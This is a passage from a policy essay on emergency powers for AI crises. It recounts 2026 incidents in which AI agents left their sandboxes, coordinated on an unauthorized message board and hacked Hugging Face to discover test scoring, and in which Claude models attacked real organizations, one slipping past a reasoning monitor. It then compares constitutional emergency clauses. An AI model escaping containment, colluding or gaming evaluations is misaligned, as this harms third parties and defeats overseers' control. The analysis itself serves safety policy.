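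*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending the country's emergency system, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. The paper finds that concrete measures for prevention and warning are still under development, and suggests borrowing from the safety policies of AI companies. Under such a policy, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and decides in advance what precautions each result will require.

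Planning of this kind doesn't answer Schmitt by itself, because a one-party state can run excellent drills and still leave its leaders free to do what they like. An answer also needs limits that leaders cannot remove on their own and review by someone they do not control. The FRONTIER Act is strongest on these two points, while Sobel's amendment is better on drills and communication.

The American bills mostly neglect recovery. Lieu's bill, for example, has no rules about when a company may turn a system back on after a shutdown. A company losing millions of dollars a day will want to restart as soon as it has a plausible explanation for the incident, but an official who might be blamed for a second one will want to wait for certainty, which may never come. Without a rule, the outcome may depend on which of them has more political influence at the time.

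Sobel's amendment would require an operator to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before its data center could resume work. This rule might not apply if the minister had switched off a single AI system and left the data center running. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to state in each order what the developer must do to have it lifted. This gives the developer a definite goal, but the Secretary has to write the conditions at the start of the emergency, when people know least about what went wrong. A better rule would let the Secretary revise the conditions as the investigation continues, but require a judge to approve any change that made them harder to meet.

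## How fast AI crises have moved and who acted

The case for authorizing emergency responses in advance rests on the premise that some AI crises will leave no time to deliberate. A decisionist can start from the same premise and conclude that one person must be free to decide. In 2026, several AI systems broke into real computer networks, and the companies involved have published enough dates to show how much time people had and how they used it.

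### When there is time to deliberate

A crisis leaves time to deliberate only if detecting the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision together take less time than the crisis needs to do serious harm:

*detection + decision + action < time to serious harm*

Arguments about emergency powers are mostly about decision time, because votes and hearings lengthen it. The time it takes to detect a crisis and the time it takes to carry out a response matter just as much. If a fire reaches the house next door in 20 minutes and nobody smells smoke for 25, letting the fire chief send an engine without the council's permission won't stop the fire from reaching that house.

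Delay does more damage when the harm is growing. Suppose an AI system is breaking into computers and the harm doubles every hour. If officials hear about it at once but take six hours to decide what to do, the harm will grow to 2⁶ = 64 times its initial level. If nobody notices for the first six hours either, it will grow to 2¹² = 4,096 times that level. Each hour saved in detecting the problem or deciding what to do halves the total.

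Growth like this can't last. If one infected computer became two after an hour and the number kept doubling every hour, there would be more than eight billion after 33 hours, or about one for every person alive. Long before then, the attacker would run out of vulnerable machines, computing power or money, or owners would start disconnecting their computers. Hourly doubling may describe the first few hours of a crisis, but not a whole week. The spread could still do serious harm before it stops, for example by reaching every hospital in a country.

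### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Many agents received tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by staff of two outside research groups, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

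The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission during training | An OpenAI team noticed at around this time |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the security test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
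| July 4–7 | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted the tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | No alert led to their discovery until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face cut off network access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | Turned back to OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
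| July 19 | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's servers | An alert started an investigation |
| July 20 | | OpenAI found the connection, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |
| July 23 | | A White House official said the president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that was mainly responsible |

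The agents regained internet access 12 days before OpenAI began to contain them. The four-day figure from Lieu's office matches only the activity that Hugging Face could reconstruct. That activity ran from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, according to the company's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face was much faster, ending the intrusion about two days after the agents first ran commands on its servers. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, it acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on those servers. But those two days included most of a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) promises that a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old system was slower. Several of Hugging Face's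 monitoring tools had picked up signs of the attack, but according to the IT company noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody gave those signs enough priority or connected them during the attack.

Very little of this delay came from deliberation. OpenAI's staff could stop a test without a government's permission or a vote. When they reviewed the alert on June 27, they judged that the test could continue, an understandable mistake because a security test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. They switched something off on July 5, but the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. An automatic halt might have stopped the agents earlier, but it would have done little good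 if OpenAI had restarted them just as quickly.

Halting a test also does little harm. A false alarm on June 27 would mainly have delayed an evaluation, so a developer's own test environment is one of the easiest places to install an automatic response with a sensitive trigger.

No government did anything to stop the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's own staff had already dealt with it by the time the company reported it to law enforcement. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). That disclosure came eight days after the intrusion had ended, so even Schmitt's sovereign, with unlimited emergency powers, could not have acted on it in time. The reporting deadline in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would have let OpenAI wait until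 early August.

An earlier political response could have been worse than none. For four days after its first disclosure, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Schneier on Security predicts that an international crisis would have followed if the model had come from a Chinese company. A president who learned of the attack on July 16 might have suspected a foreign government and retaliated before the attacker was identified. Hugging Face could disconnect the intruder without knowing who it was. So responders can often contain an attack quickly but take much longer to decide who is responsible for it.

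### Fast actions and slower harm

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. On the busiest day, July 11, there were 7,677, or about one every 11 seconds. A person at a keyboard might keep up that pace for only a few minutes. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. That is slow compared with financial markets, but fast enough to happen overnight while an engineer is away from work.

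The attack peaked on July 11 and then slowed. By noze's figures, the daily count fell from 3,779 actions on July 9 to 1,135 on July 10, jumped to 7,677 on July 11, and fell to 3,892 and then 1,130 over the next two days. METR found that activity on the message board also peaked on July 11. Many agents in two large batches stopped early on July 12, and the investigators could not explain why so many stopped together. The batches ended before Hugging Face cut the agents off, so the attack was limited partly by how OpenAI had set up its tests.

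The known harm was modest compared with the amount of activity. The agents took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, but the only customer content Hugging Face found they had accessed was five datasets connected with the tests. Neither company found that the agents had altered public models. Their goal was narrow, and by OpenAI's account they did not improve their scores.

But this doesn't show that serious harm would have taken several more days. The agents had gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's source code. If they had been trying to plant malicious software in files that thousands of companies use, they might have done so on the first night. A responder at three in the morning on July 12 could not have known that the intruder only wanted help with a test. The responder's time limit depended on how soon serious harm could occur, which was probably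 hours, even though actual harm built up more slowly and stayed small.

Hugging Face also used AI agents in its response, to go through the attacker's records in hours instead of the days it says this would usually take. It tried commercial models first, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. Choosing a model early is a small example of preparing a response in advance, and it saves time without giving anybody a new legal power.

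### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search missed.

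The earliest of these incidents happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. The other three date from April or later. Anthropic began its search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. The attacks were much shorter, at about 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

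Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code for the programming language Python. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it. Claude used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Anthropic learned of the incident only in its July review. A committee could not have met within that hour, and even a duty engineer would have needed to be paying close attention. This is the clearest case of an automatic system acting where people would probably have acted too late.

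In another case, an internal research model stopped its own attack after concluding that the target was real. This behavior is unreliable, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same attack.

Anthropic at first described the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September it revised that view, finding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. It also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the attacks. Monitors that block actions as they happen did so reliably, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the PyPI case because it concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated. An automatic response can therefore fail, even when it is fast enough, if it relies on the attacker's own account of events.

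### The June shutdown of Fable 5

The U.S. government did act in June, when it had more time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

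The legal basis was export control, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under the "deemed exports" rule, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

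Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or word requests to get around its safeguards, and then use it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic answered that the problem was narrow and that people could do the same with other models already on the market. It also complained that the government had not given it detailed written evidence.

Accounts differ on what happened before the order. According to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, the White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said that nobody had shown it one that produced a harmful result. The government had presented its evidence orally, so it is hard for outsiders to tell who was right. The two sides had also clashed earlier in the year, when the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a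 "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

About two weeks into the shutdown, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 American companies and agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to the government's priorities. The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests. The parties settled through private letters, and the government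 published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied it.

Much of this fits Posner and Vermeule's thesis. The executive acted first, under an old law with a different main purpose, and the dispute ended in a bargain rather than a court ruling. Senators sent a letter about the case on August 3, almost five weeks after the controls ended. Political pressure seems to have restrained the administration at least a little, since American investors and executives complained that the shutdown was helping Chinese competitors. Anthropic was also under pressure, because it held federal contracts and was preparing to go public. It left the dispute with commitments that would outlast the shutdown.

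But Posner and Vermeule explain executive dominance partly by speed and public fear, and neither factor explains much here. The order came three days after the release, and the stated concern was what hostile users might do, not an attack under way. Perhaps officials had secret evidence that foreign hackers were about to use the jailbreak. That could justify cutting off access on a Friday evening, but it would not explain why no standard had been published 18 days later. The case is better evidence for their broader claim that law restrains presidents weakly even when there is no crisis. But the problem may be that Congress had delegated a very broad power, since nobody has shown that the administration broke the law.

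The improvisation was also avoidable. People had been jailbreaking AI models for years, so the danger was foreseeable. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI innovation and security on June 2, ten days before the directive, and his officials could have written a procedure for suspending a model at the same time. Maldonado suggests one based on how software companies handle security flaws. The government would disclose the jailbreak to the developer in confidence, give it a set period to fix the problem, and restrict the model only if that failed. The restrictions could at first cover only the dangerous behavior. This process would be too slow if attackers were already using the jailbreak, but a procedure could include a faster track for that case.

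A written procedure might also have produced a better order. The directive sorted users by nationality because export controls work that way. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreigners from Americans, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost access. British lawmakers said hospitals in their country had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

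By early August the White House had made its reviews of new models more formal, but Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, objects that much of the process was still secret. Officials may now know in advance what they will do, which answers the complaint about improvisation. But a secret process doesn't help a developer find out what would get its model switched off, or help a court decide whether officials followed their own rules.

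### Which crises left time to deliberate

The June case left enough time for a hearing before a judge, and probably for questions from a committee of Congress. The people who could have responded to Anthropic's incidents also had plenty of time, but the incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months. They stopped the tests within a day of learning about the incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in was slow enough for a duty engineer with good alerts and clear instructions to respond, but too fast for a legislature and, given how late the White House heard about it, for a president. Only the PyPI package moved at anything like the speed of the 2010 Flash Crash, when American share prices suddenly fell and recovered in less than an hour. So far, the incidents support giving powers in advance to the people on duty more strongly than they support relying on a sovereign or a fully automatic system.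 They also suggest that power alone won't be enough, because OpenAI's on-call staff were already able to get the test stopped.

Later crises may be faster. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot and said it might be the last one.

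A handful of incidents can't show what is typical, especially when companies choose which ones to describe. State laws require companies to report some incidents, but California concluded that the break-in did not meet its threshold, as Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

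California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If that is right, several companies have records that would help show how fast these crises usually move.

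Arnold and Llerena want companies to report how long they took to detect an incident and then to stop it. To test the time condition, investigators would also have to know, for each incident, when the system first did something unauthorized, when a monitor first flagged it, when someone able to stop it understood the warning, and when the activity ended. The hardest part would be estimating when serious harm first became possible, because in most cases the harm never happened.

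If most of the delay came after the warning but before anyone understood it, as at OpenAI in June, better alerts and stricter instructions for night staff would help more than new legal powers. If serious harm often became possible before anyone could have read the warning, only an automatic response would have been fast enough. The records should include incidents that staff stopped within minutes, because they are the best evidence that people can respond in time and companies have little reason to publicize them.

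## What constitutional emergency clauses have done in practice

Anyone given the power to act quickly in an AI crisis could abuse it. Most governments already hold comparable powers, because their constitutions let them suspend some of the usual rules in an emergency. France adopted the first modern clause of this kind in 1795. Such a clause might restrain a government by setting limits that apply even in an emergency, or it might give the government powers it would not otherwise have dared to take.

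### What the clauses allow

About 90 percent of countries now have an emergency clause in their constitution. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) compared the clauses in 351 past and present constitutions. In 2017, 81 percent of the clauses they had data on let the head of state declare the emergency, up from 59 percent in 1950. Just over half required someone else, most often parliament, to approve the declaration. Only 36 percent both set a time limit and left extensions to the legislature, and 15 percent expressly banned dissolving the legislature during an emergency.

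Bjørnskov and Voigt score each clause from 0 (tight limits on the executive) to 1 (no limits). Half of the score measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, which depends on who declares it, who must approve it, and how many kinds of event qualify. The other half measures the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, censoring the press or seizing property. Ghana's score rose from 0.14 in its 1957 constitution to 0.51 in its 1969 constitution. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so the text of a clause is a poor guide to the kind of government that will use it.

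The score leaves out time limits, so studies that rely on it can't show whether time limits work, even though nearly everyone who designs emergency powers recommends them.

### Whether larger powers bring more emergencies

Some of the evidence suggests that emergency clauses restrain governments. Countries without such a clause declare emergencies more often than countries with one, and they usually do so under an ordinary statute. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found signs that even governments installed by military coups respond to constitutional limits. They also found that governments declare more emergencies when the constitution makes doing so easier.

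The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a fairer comparison, because almost every country faced the same virus at about the same time. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments, roughly half the world's total, had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, estimated how likely each government was to declare one on each day. Governments that stood to gain larger powers from a declaration were considerably more likely to make one. How easy it was to declare an emergency made no clear difference this time, perhaps because few parliaments would have refused in the spring of 2020.

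Bjørnskov and Voigt's estimates show that governments became more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose, so their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant goes further than their results. Governments seem to have responded both to the danger and to the extra power that a declaration would give them.

The evidence of abuse is also weaker than they suggest. They counted 132 actions against journalists, such as arrests and new restrictions on reporting, and governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take them than governments that had not. Among autocracies, however, 52 percent of those with large emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 percent of those with small ones. Democracies showed no clear difference.

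Governments can also avoid the emergency clause by using decrees instead. Among democracies with modest emergency powers, 79 percent of those with weak powers to rule by decree declared an emergency, compared with 41 percent of those with strong decree powers. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead of declaring an emergency.

Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg give a more hopeful account of the pandemic in *The Bound Executive*, arguing that courts, legislatures and regional governments did a lot to constrain national leaders. Bjørnskov and Voigt answer that dozens of lawsuits also show how often those leaders tried to exceed their powers. Both claims can be true, because a court can enforce a limit only after someone has broken it.

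Some governments break the emergency clause itself. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 unlawful emergencies among 853 declarations, or about 13 percent. The count includes emergencies that a government declared or conducted unlawfully, or kept going past the legal limit. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies, and political turmoil led to more of them than natural disasters did.

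The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies were then more likely in democracies and in countries with a stronger rule of law. One possible reason is that breaches are easier to find where courts are independent. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely under more permissive clauses, which is surprising because such clauses leave a government less to violate. Machiavelli hoped that a republic with a lawful way to act quickly would not need to break its laws, but these results suggest that generous powers are not enough to keep a government within the law.

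### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if four in every hundred democracies normally eroded in a given year, about seven would do so under an emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the exact size of the effect seems to depend on the method of analysis.

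This correlation could arise even if emergencies did no damage. Suppose that 20 of 100 governments want to weaken democracy, and that half of these succeed whether or not they declare an emergency. Ten of the 20 declare one, and so do ten of the 80 well-meaning governments. Democracy then declines in five of the 20 countries that declared an emergency and in five of the 80 that did not. Decline is therefore four times as common in the countries that declared one.

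Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also make the illness worse. The crisis behind an emergency may itself damage democracy. The effect of the clauses is similarly hard to isolate, because a country with a history of coups and uprisings may write a stronger clause and then suffer more emergencies and more democratic decline from the same conflicts.

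Natural disasters give slightly better evidence of what emergency powers do, since a government cannot cause an earthquake to get more power. Among disasters affecting similar numbers of people, Bjørnskov and Voigt found more deaths in countries whose constitutions grant larger emergency powers. But they found this whether or not the government declared an emergency. If the powers caused the extra deaths, the difference should appear mainly when governments were using them. Large emergency powers may instead be partly a sign that a government handles disasters badly.

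Case studies can show how an emergency contributes to decline. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how Turkey's government used the emergency that followed the failed 2016 coup to purge judges and civil servants, close media outlets and replace the parliamentary system with a presidential one. The institute chose five countries where democracy had already declined, so its study can't show how often emergencies end harmlessly, though the institute acknowledges that many do.

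### Five clauses and how they worked

The statistics group together clauses that work very differently. The table shows the rules in force when each emergency began.

| Case | Who declared | Who could confirm or end it | Time limit | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930–33 | President, with a minister's signature | Parliament could revoke measures, but the president could dissolve parliament | None | Courts mostly deferred |
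| France, 1961 | President, after consultations | Only the president could end it | None | The highest administrative court refused to review the decision |
| India, 1975–77 | President, on the prime minister's advice | Parliament had to approve within two months | None after approval | Parliament soon barred it |
| El Salvador, from 2022 | Legislative Assembly, at the president's request | The Assembly | 30 days, renewable | The Assembly had replaced the judges in 2021 |
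| South Korea, 2024 | President, after a cabinet meeting | A majority of all members of parliament could end it | None | The Constitutional Court, in the president's impeachment trial |

Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order. It named seven rights he could suspend and left the details to a later statute, which parliament, the Reichstag, never passed. The president had to revoke any measure if the Reichstag demanded it, but another article let him dissolve the Reichstag. On July 18, 1930, 236 deputies, a narrow majority, voted to revoke decrees that had enacted the chancellor's budget. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and reissued the decrees before a new Reichstag could meet.

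In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued at least 60 emergency decrees. The day after the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hindenburg suspended all seven of the rights that Article 48 allowed him to suspend, and they stayed suspended until Nazi rule ended. Article 48 was not the only cause of the republic's collapse. The first president, Friedrich Ebert, had used it more than 130 times, sometimes against armed uprisings, and the republic survived his presidency. By 1930 the parties could often agree to reject the government's policy but not to form a government, a problem no emergency clause could have fixed.

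Article 16 of France's constitution gives parliament no vote on whether an emergency begins or ends, but the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly during one. Charles de Gaulle invoked it on April 23, 1961, after four retired generals seized Algiers. The revolt collapsed within three days, but de Gaulle kept his emergency powers for more than five months, until September 29. Parliament met during this time but could not stop him. France remained a democracy partly because de Gaulle was willing to give the powers up.

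A 2008 amendment requires France's Constitutional Council to examine after 60 days whether the conditions for an emergency still exist. Under that rule, the council would have had to review de Gaulle's emergency in June 1961, more than three months before he ended it. The council issues a public opinion rather than an order, so a president might ignore it, but he would have to do so openly.

### India's stricter clause

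Late on June 25, 1975, India's president signed a proclamation of emergency at the request of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, whom a court had found guilty of electoral malpractice 13 days earlier. Her cabinet heard about it the next morning. The constitution allowed an emergency for "internal disturbance", a term that could describe almost any large protest. Parliament approved the emergency while many opposition members were in jail, then barred courts from reviewing emergency declarations and postponed the next election.

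During India's emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indira Gandhi's government detained more than 100,000 people, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that they could not challenge their detention. The emergency lasted 21 months and ended after Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost.

The new majority used the 44th Amendment of 1978 to rewrite the clause. The amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" and required the cabinet to put its advice in writing. Both houses must now approve an emergency within a month, and again every six months, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members. The lower house can end an emergency by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can demand a special sitting to vote on it.

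No Indian government declared another national emergency in the next four decades. The amendment is probably part of the reason, but later prime ministers also knew that voters had voted Gandhi out, and they had other powers to use. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, India imposed its strict pandemic lockdown in 2020 by executive decree, without declaring an emergency or involving parliament. The Israel Democracy Institute describes Narendra Modi's government as using regional emergency powers and so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

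### El Salvador's thirty-day emergencies

El Salvador's emergency clause looks strict. A suspension of rights lapses after 30 days unless the government or legislature issues a new decree, and suspending the rights of people under arrest requires the votes of three-quarters of all deputies. Bjørnskov and Voigt place the country's 1983 constitution in their "strong legislature" group of emergency clauses, which on average gives the executive less power than any other group.

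On March 27, 2022, the day after gangs killed 62 people, 67 of the 84 deputies in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly voted to suspend several rights. Over the next three years, the Assembly extended the suspension about three dozen times, and police arrested more than 80,000 people. Murders fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024, according to official figures. Many Salvadorans supported the measures, so the deputies were not simply ignoring the public when they extended them. But a monthly vote does little to restrain a president whose party controls the result. The same majority had replaced the country's top constitutional judges in May 2021, so a serious court challenge was also unlikely.

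These votes allow a rough test of Ackerman's rising majorities. Sixty-seven of 84 is 79.8 percent, so under an 80 percent rule the extension would have failed by one vote if nobody had changed sides. The government would have had a strong reason to win over one more legislator. After the 2024 election, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies held 57 of 60 seats, or 95 percent, so even Ackerman's highest threshold would have made no difference.

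Hungary's 2011 constitution is also in the "strong legislature" family, despite scoring 0.71 for the powers it gives the executive. A required majority does not protect the opposition when the governing party already has it. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Viktor Orbán's government repeatedly amended the emergency rules, and that Hungary was under successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies from 2015.

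### South Korea's vote at one in the morning

At 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. He cited threats from pro-North Korean and anti-state forces, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026). *On this day in Korea* (Yu, 2026) reports that he presented the decree as a defense of the constitutional order. An order banned political activity, and soldiers went to the National Assembly with instructions to stop it from meeting. At about 1 a.m., 190 of its 300 members voted to end martial law, and nobody voted against. It ended about six hours after it began.

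The Assembly therefore needed about two and a half hours, most of which its members spent getting into the building. Posner and Vermeule base their account of slow legislatures on the U.S. Congress, but South Korea's parliament has one chamber, and its members only had to vote yes or no. They didn't need to draft a policy or assess secret evidence.

The vote was possible partly because enough members could reach the chamber. Some climbed the perimeter fence, and staff blocked doors with furniture to delay the soldiers. The Israel Democracy Institute also credits the large crowds outside and some hesitation among the security forces. If the soldiers had cleared the chamber before 151 members arrived, the Assembly could not have used its constitutional right.

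The wording of the constitution also mattered, because Article 77 obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members demand it. Yoon could not lawfully refuse on the ground that the danger was continuing, and unlike Hindenburg he had no power to dissolve the Assembly. He still took about three and a half hours to comply. Opposition parties also held 192 seats, enough to pass the motion alone, and 18 members of Yoon's own party voted with them.

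The South Korean case is strong evidence against the claim that legislatures are always too slow. It is weaker evidence about whether they will resist a frightened public, because few South Koreans believed there was an emergency before Yoon declared one. An AI crisis that had already shut down hospitals would put much more pressure on legislators to support the president. It might also disrupt the phones and transport that South Korean members needed to reach the chamber.

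A vote within two and a half hours would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face break-in, which lasted days, but too slow for the malicious package that PyPI removed after about an hour. A legislature can still be useful after others have made the first response. If officials used an AI incident as an excuse to take over newspapers' computers at midnight, a parliament with the same power as South Korea's could order them to stop by morning.

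South Korea's courts were much slower. The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, and the Constitutional Court held eleven hearings in January and February, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. The court held that it could review a declaration of martial law even though the decision was highly political, according to the translated verdict in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. It then removed Yoon by eight votes to none, I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* reports. The ruling came four months after martial law had ended, too late to protect anyone while it was in force. It may still deter the next president, especially since a criminal court later sentenced Yoon to life in prison.

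South Korea's leaders do not think the existing clause is enough. On the second anniversary, December 3, 2026, President Lee Jae Myung promised further safeguards, including a constitutional revision. The Assembly's speaker had said in November that the Assembly would lead the revision (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*).

### Which rules the evidence favors

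The cases best support letting a legislature end an emergency by a simple majority, provided the executive can neither dissolve it nor keep its members out. Weimar Germany and South Korea both gave parliament the right to revoke emergency measures, but Germany's president could dissolve parliament and South Korea's cannot, which explains much of the difference in outcomes. The two cases are almost a century apart and involve different party systems and armies, so the comparison offers moderate support at best.

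The statistical evidence is strongest for limiting the powers that an emergency gives a government. Governments that stood to gain more power declared emergencies more readily when the same virus reached all of them. For AI, this favors a short list of permitted acts, such as disconnecting a system, over a general power to do whatever is necessary. The evidence for limiting the grounds for declaring an emergency is weaker, though Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found more unlawful emergencies in countries whose constitutions listed more grounds. Adding "AI incident" to an already long list may make that problem slightly worse.

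How well a time limit works depends on who decides whether to renew the emergency powers. De Gaulle's five months show the danger of having no limit, but El Salvador's extensions show that monthly renewal can become a formality. Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend fixed limits, automatic expiry of emergency legislation and later review by courts. Their advice is sensible, but it rests more on general reasoning and Roman precedent than on their pandemic data.

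The United States could not copy South Korea's rule in an ordinary statute, because after *Chadha* the president can veto a measure that ends an emergency. Congress could instead adopt Ackerman's default and let an AI emergency power expire after a few days unless both houses voted to continue it.

A better test of these rules would follow countries that changed one part of their emergency clause, as France did in 2008, and compare them with similar countries that changed nothing. Researchers would need to compare how both groups responded to shocks that no government caused, such as earthquakes of similar strength. They would also have to count rule by decree, because otherwise a government that switched from its emergency clause to decrees would appear to have become more restrained.

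Another useful comparison would be between governing parties that hold slightly more seats than they need to renew an emergency alone and those that hold slightly fewer. These governments are probably similar in other ways, so if those with slightly too few seats ended their emergencies sooner and did less damage to courts and elections, the voting rule would be much of the reason. There may be too few such cases for a firm answer, because most clauses either require no vote on renewal or set a threshold that a governing party can easily meet.

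## Whether emergency triggers can be written in words and numbers

South Korea's National Assembly could end martial law without agreeing on what an emergency is, because its members only had to vote. But whoever starts an emergency response has to decide whether the facts fit the words of a law. A broad trigger can fail, as India's "internal disturbance" showed, and a narrow one can fail in the opposite way, by leaving out an event nearly everyone would want included.

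### Giant cats and vehicles in the park

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He imagined an animal that looks like a cat but grows gigantic, or comes back to life after it dies. People use the word "cat" every day without trouble, yet its meaning doesn't settle whether this animal is a cat. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague, but a builders' merchant can fix that by deciding that a heap weighs at least 100 kilograms. No such decision removes open texture completely, because an unforeseen case may always turn up.

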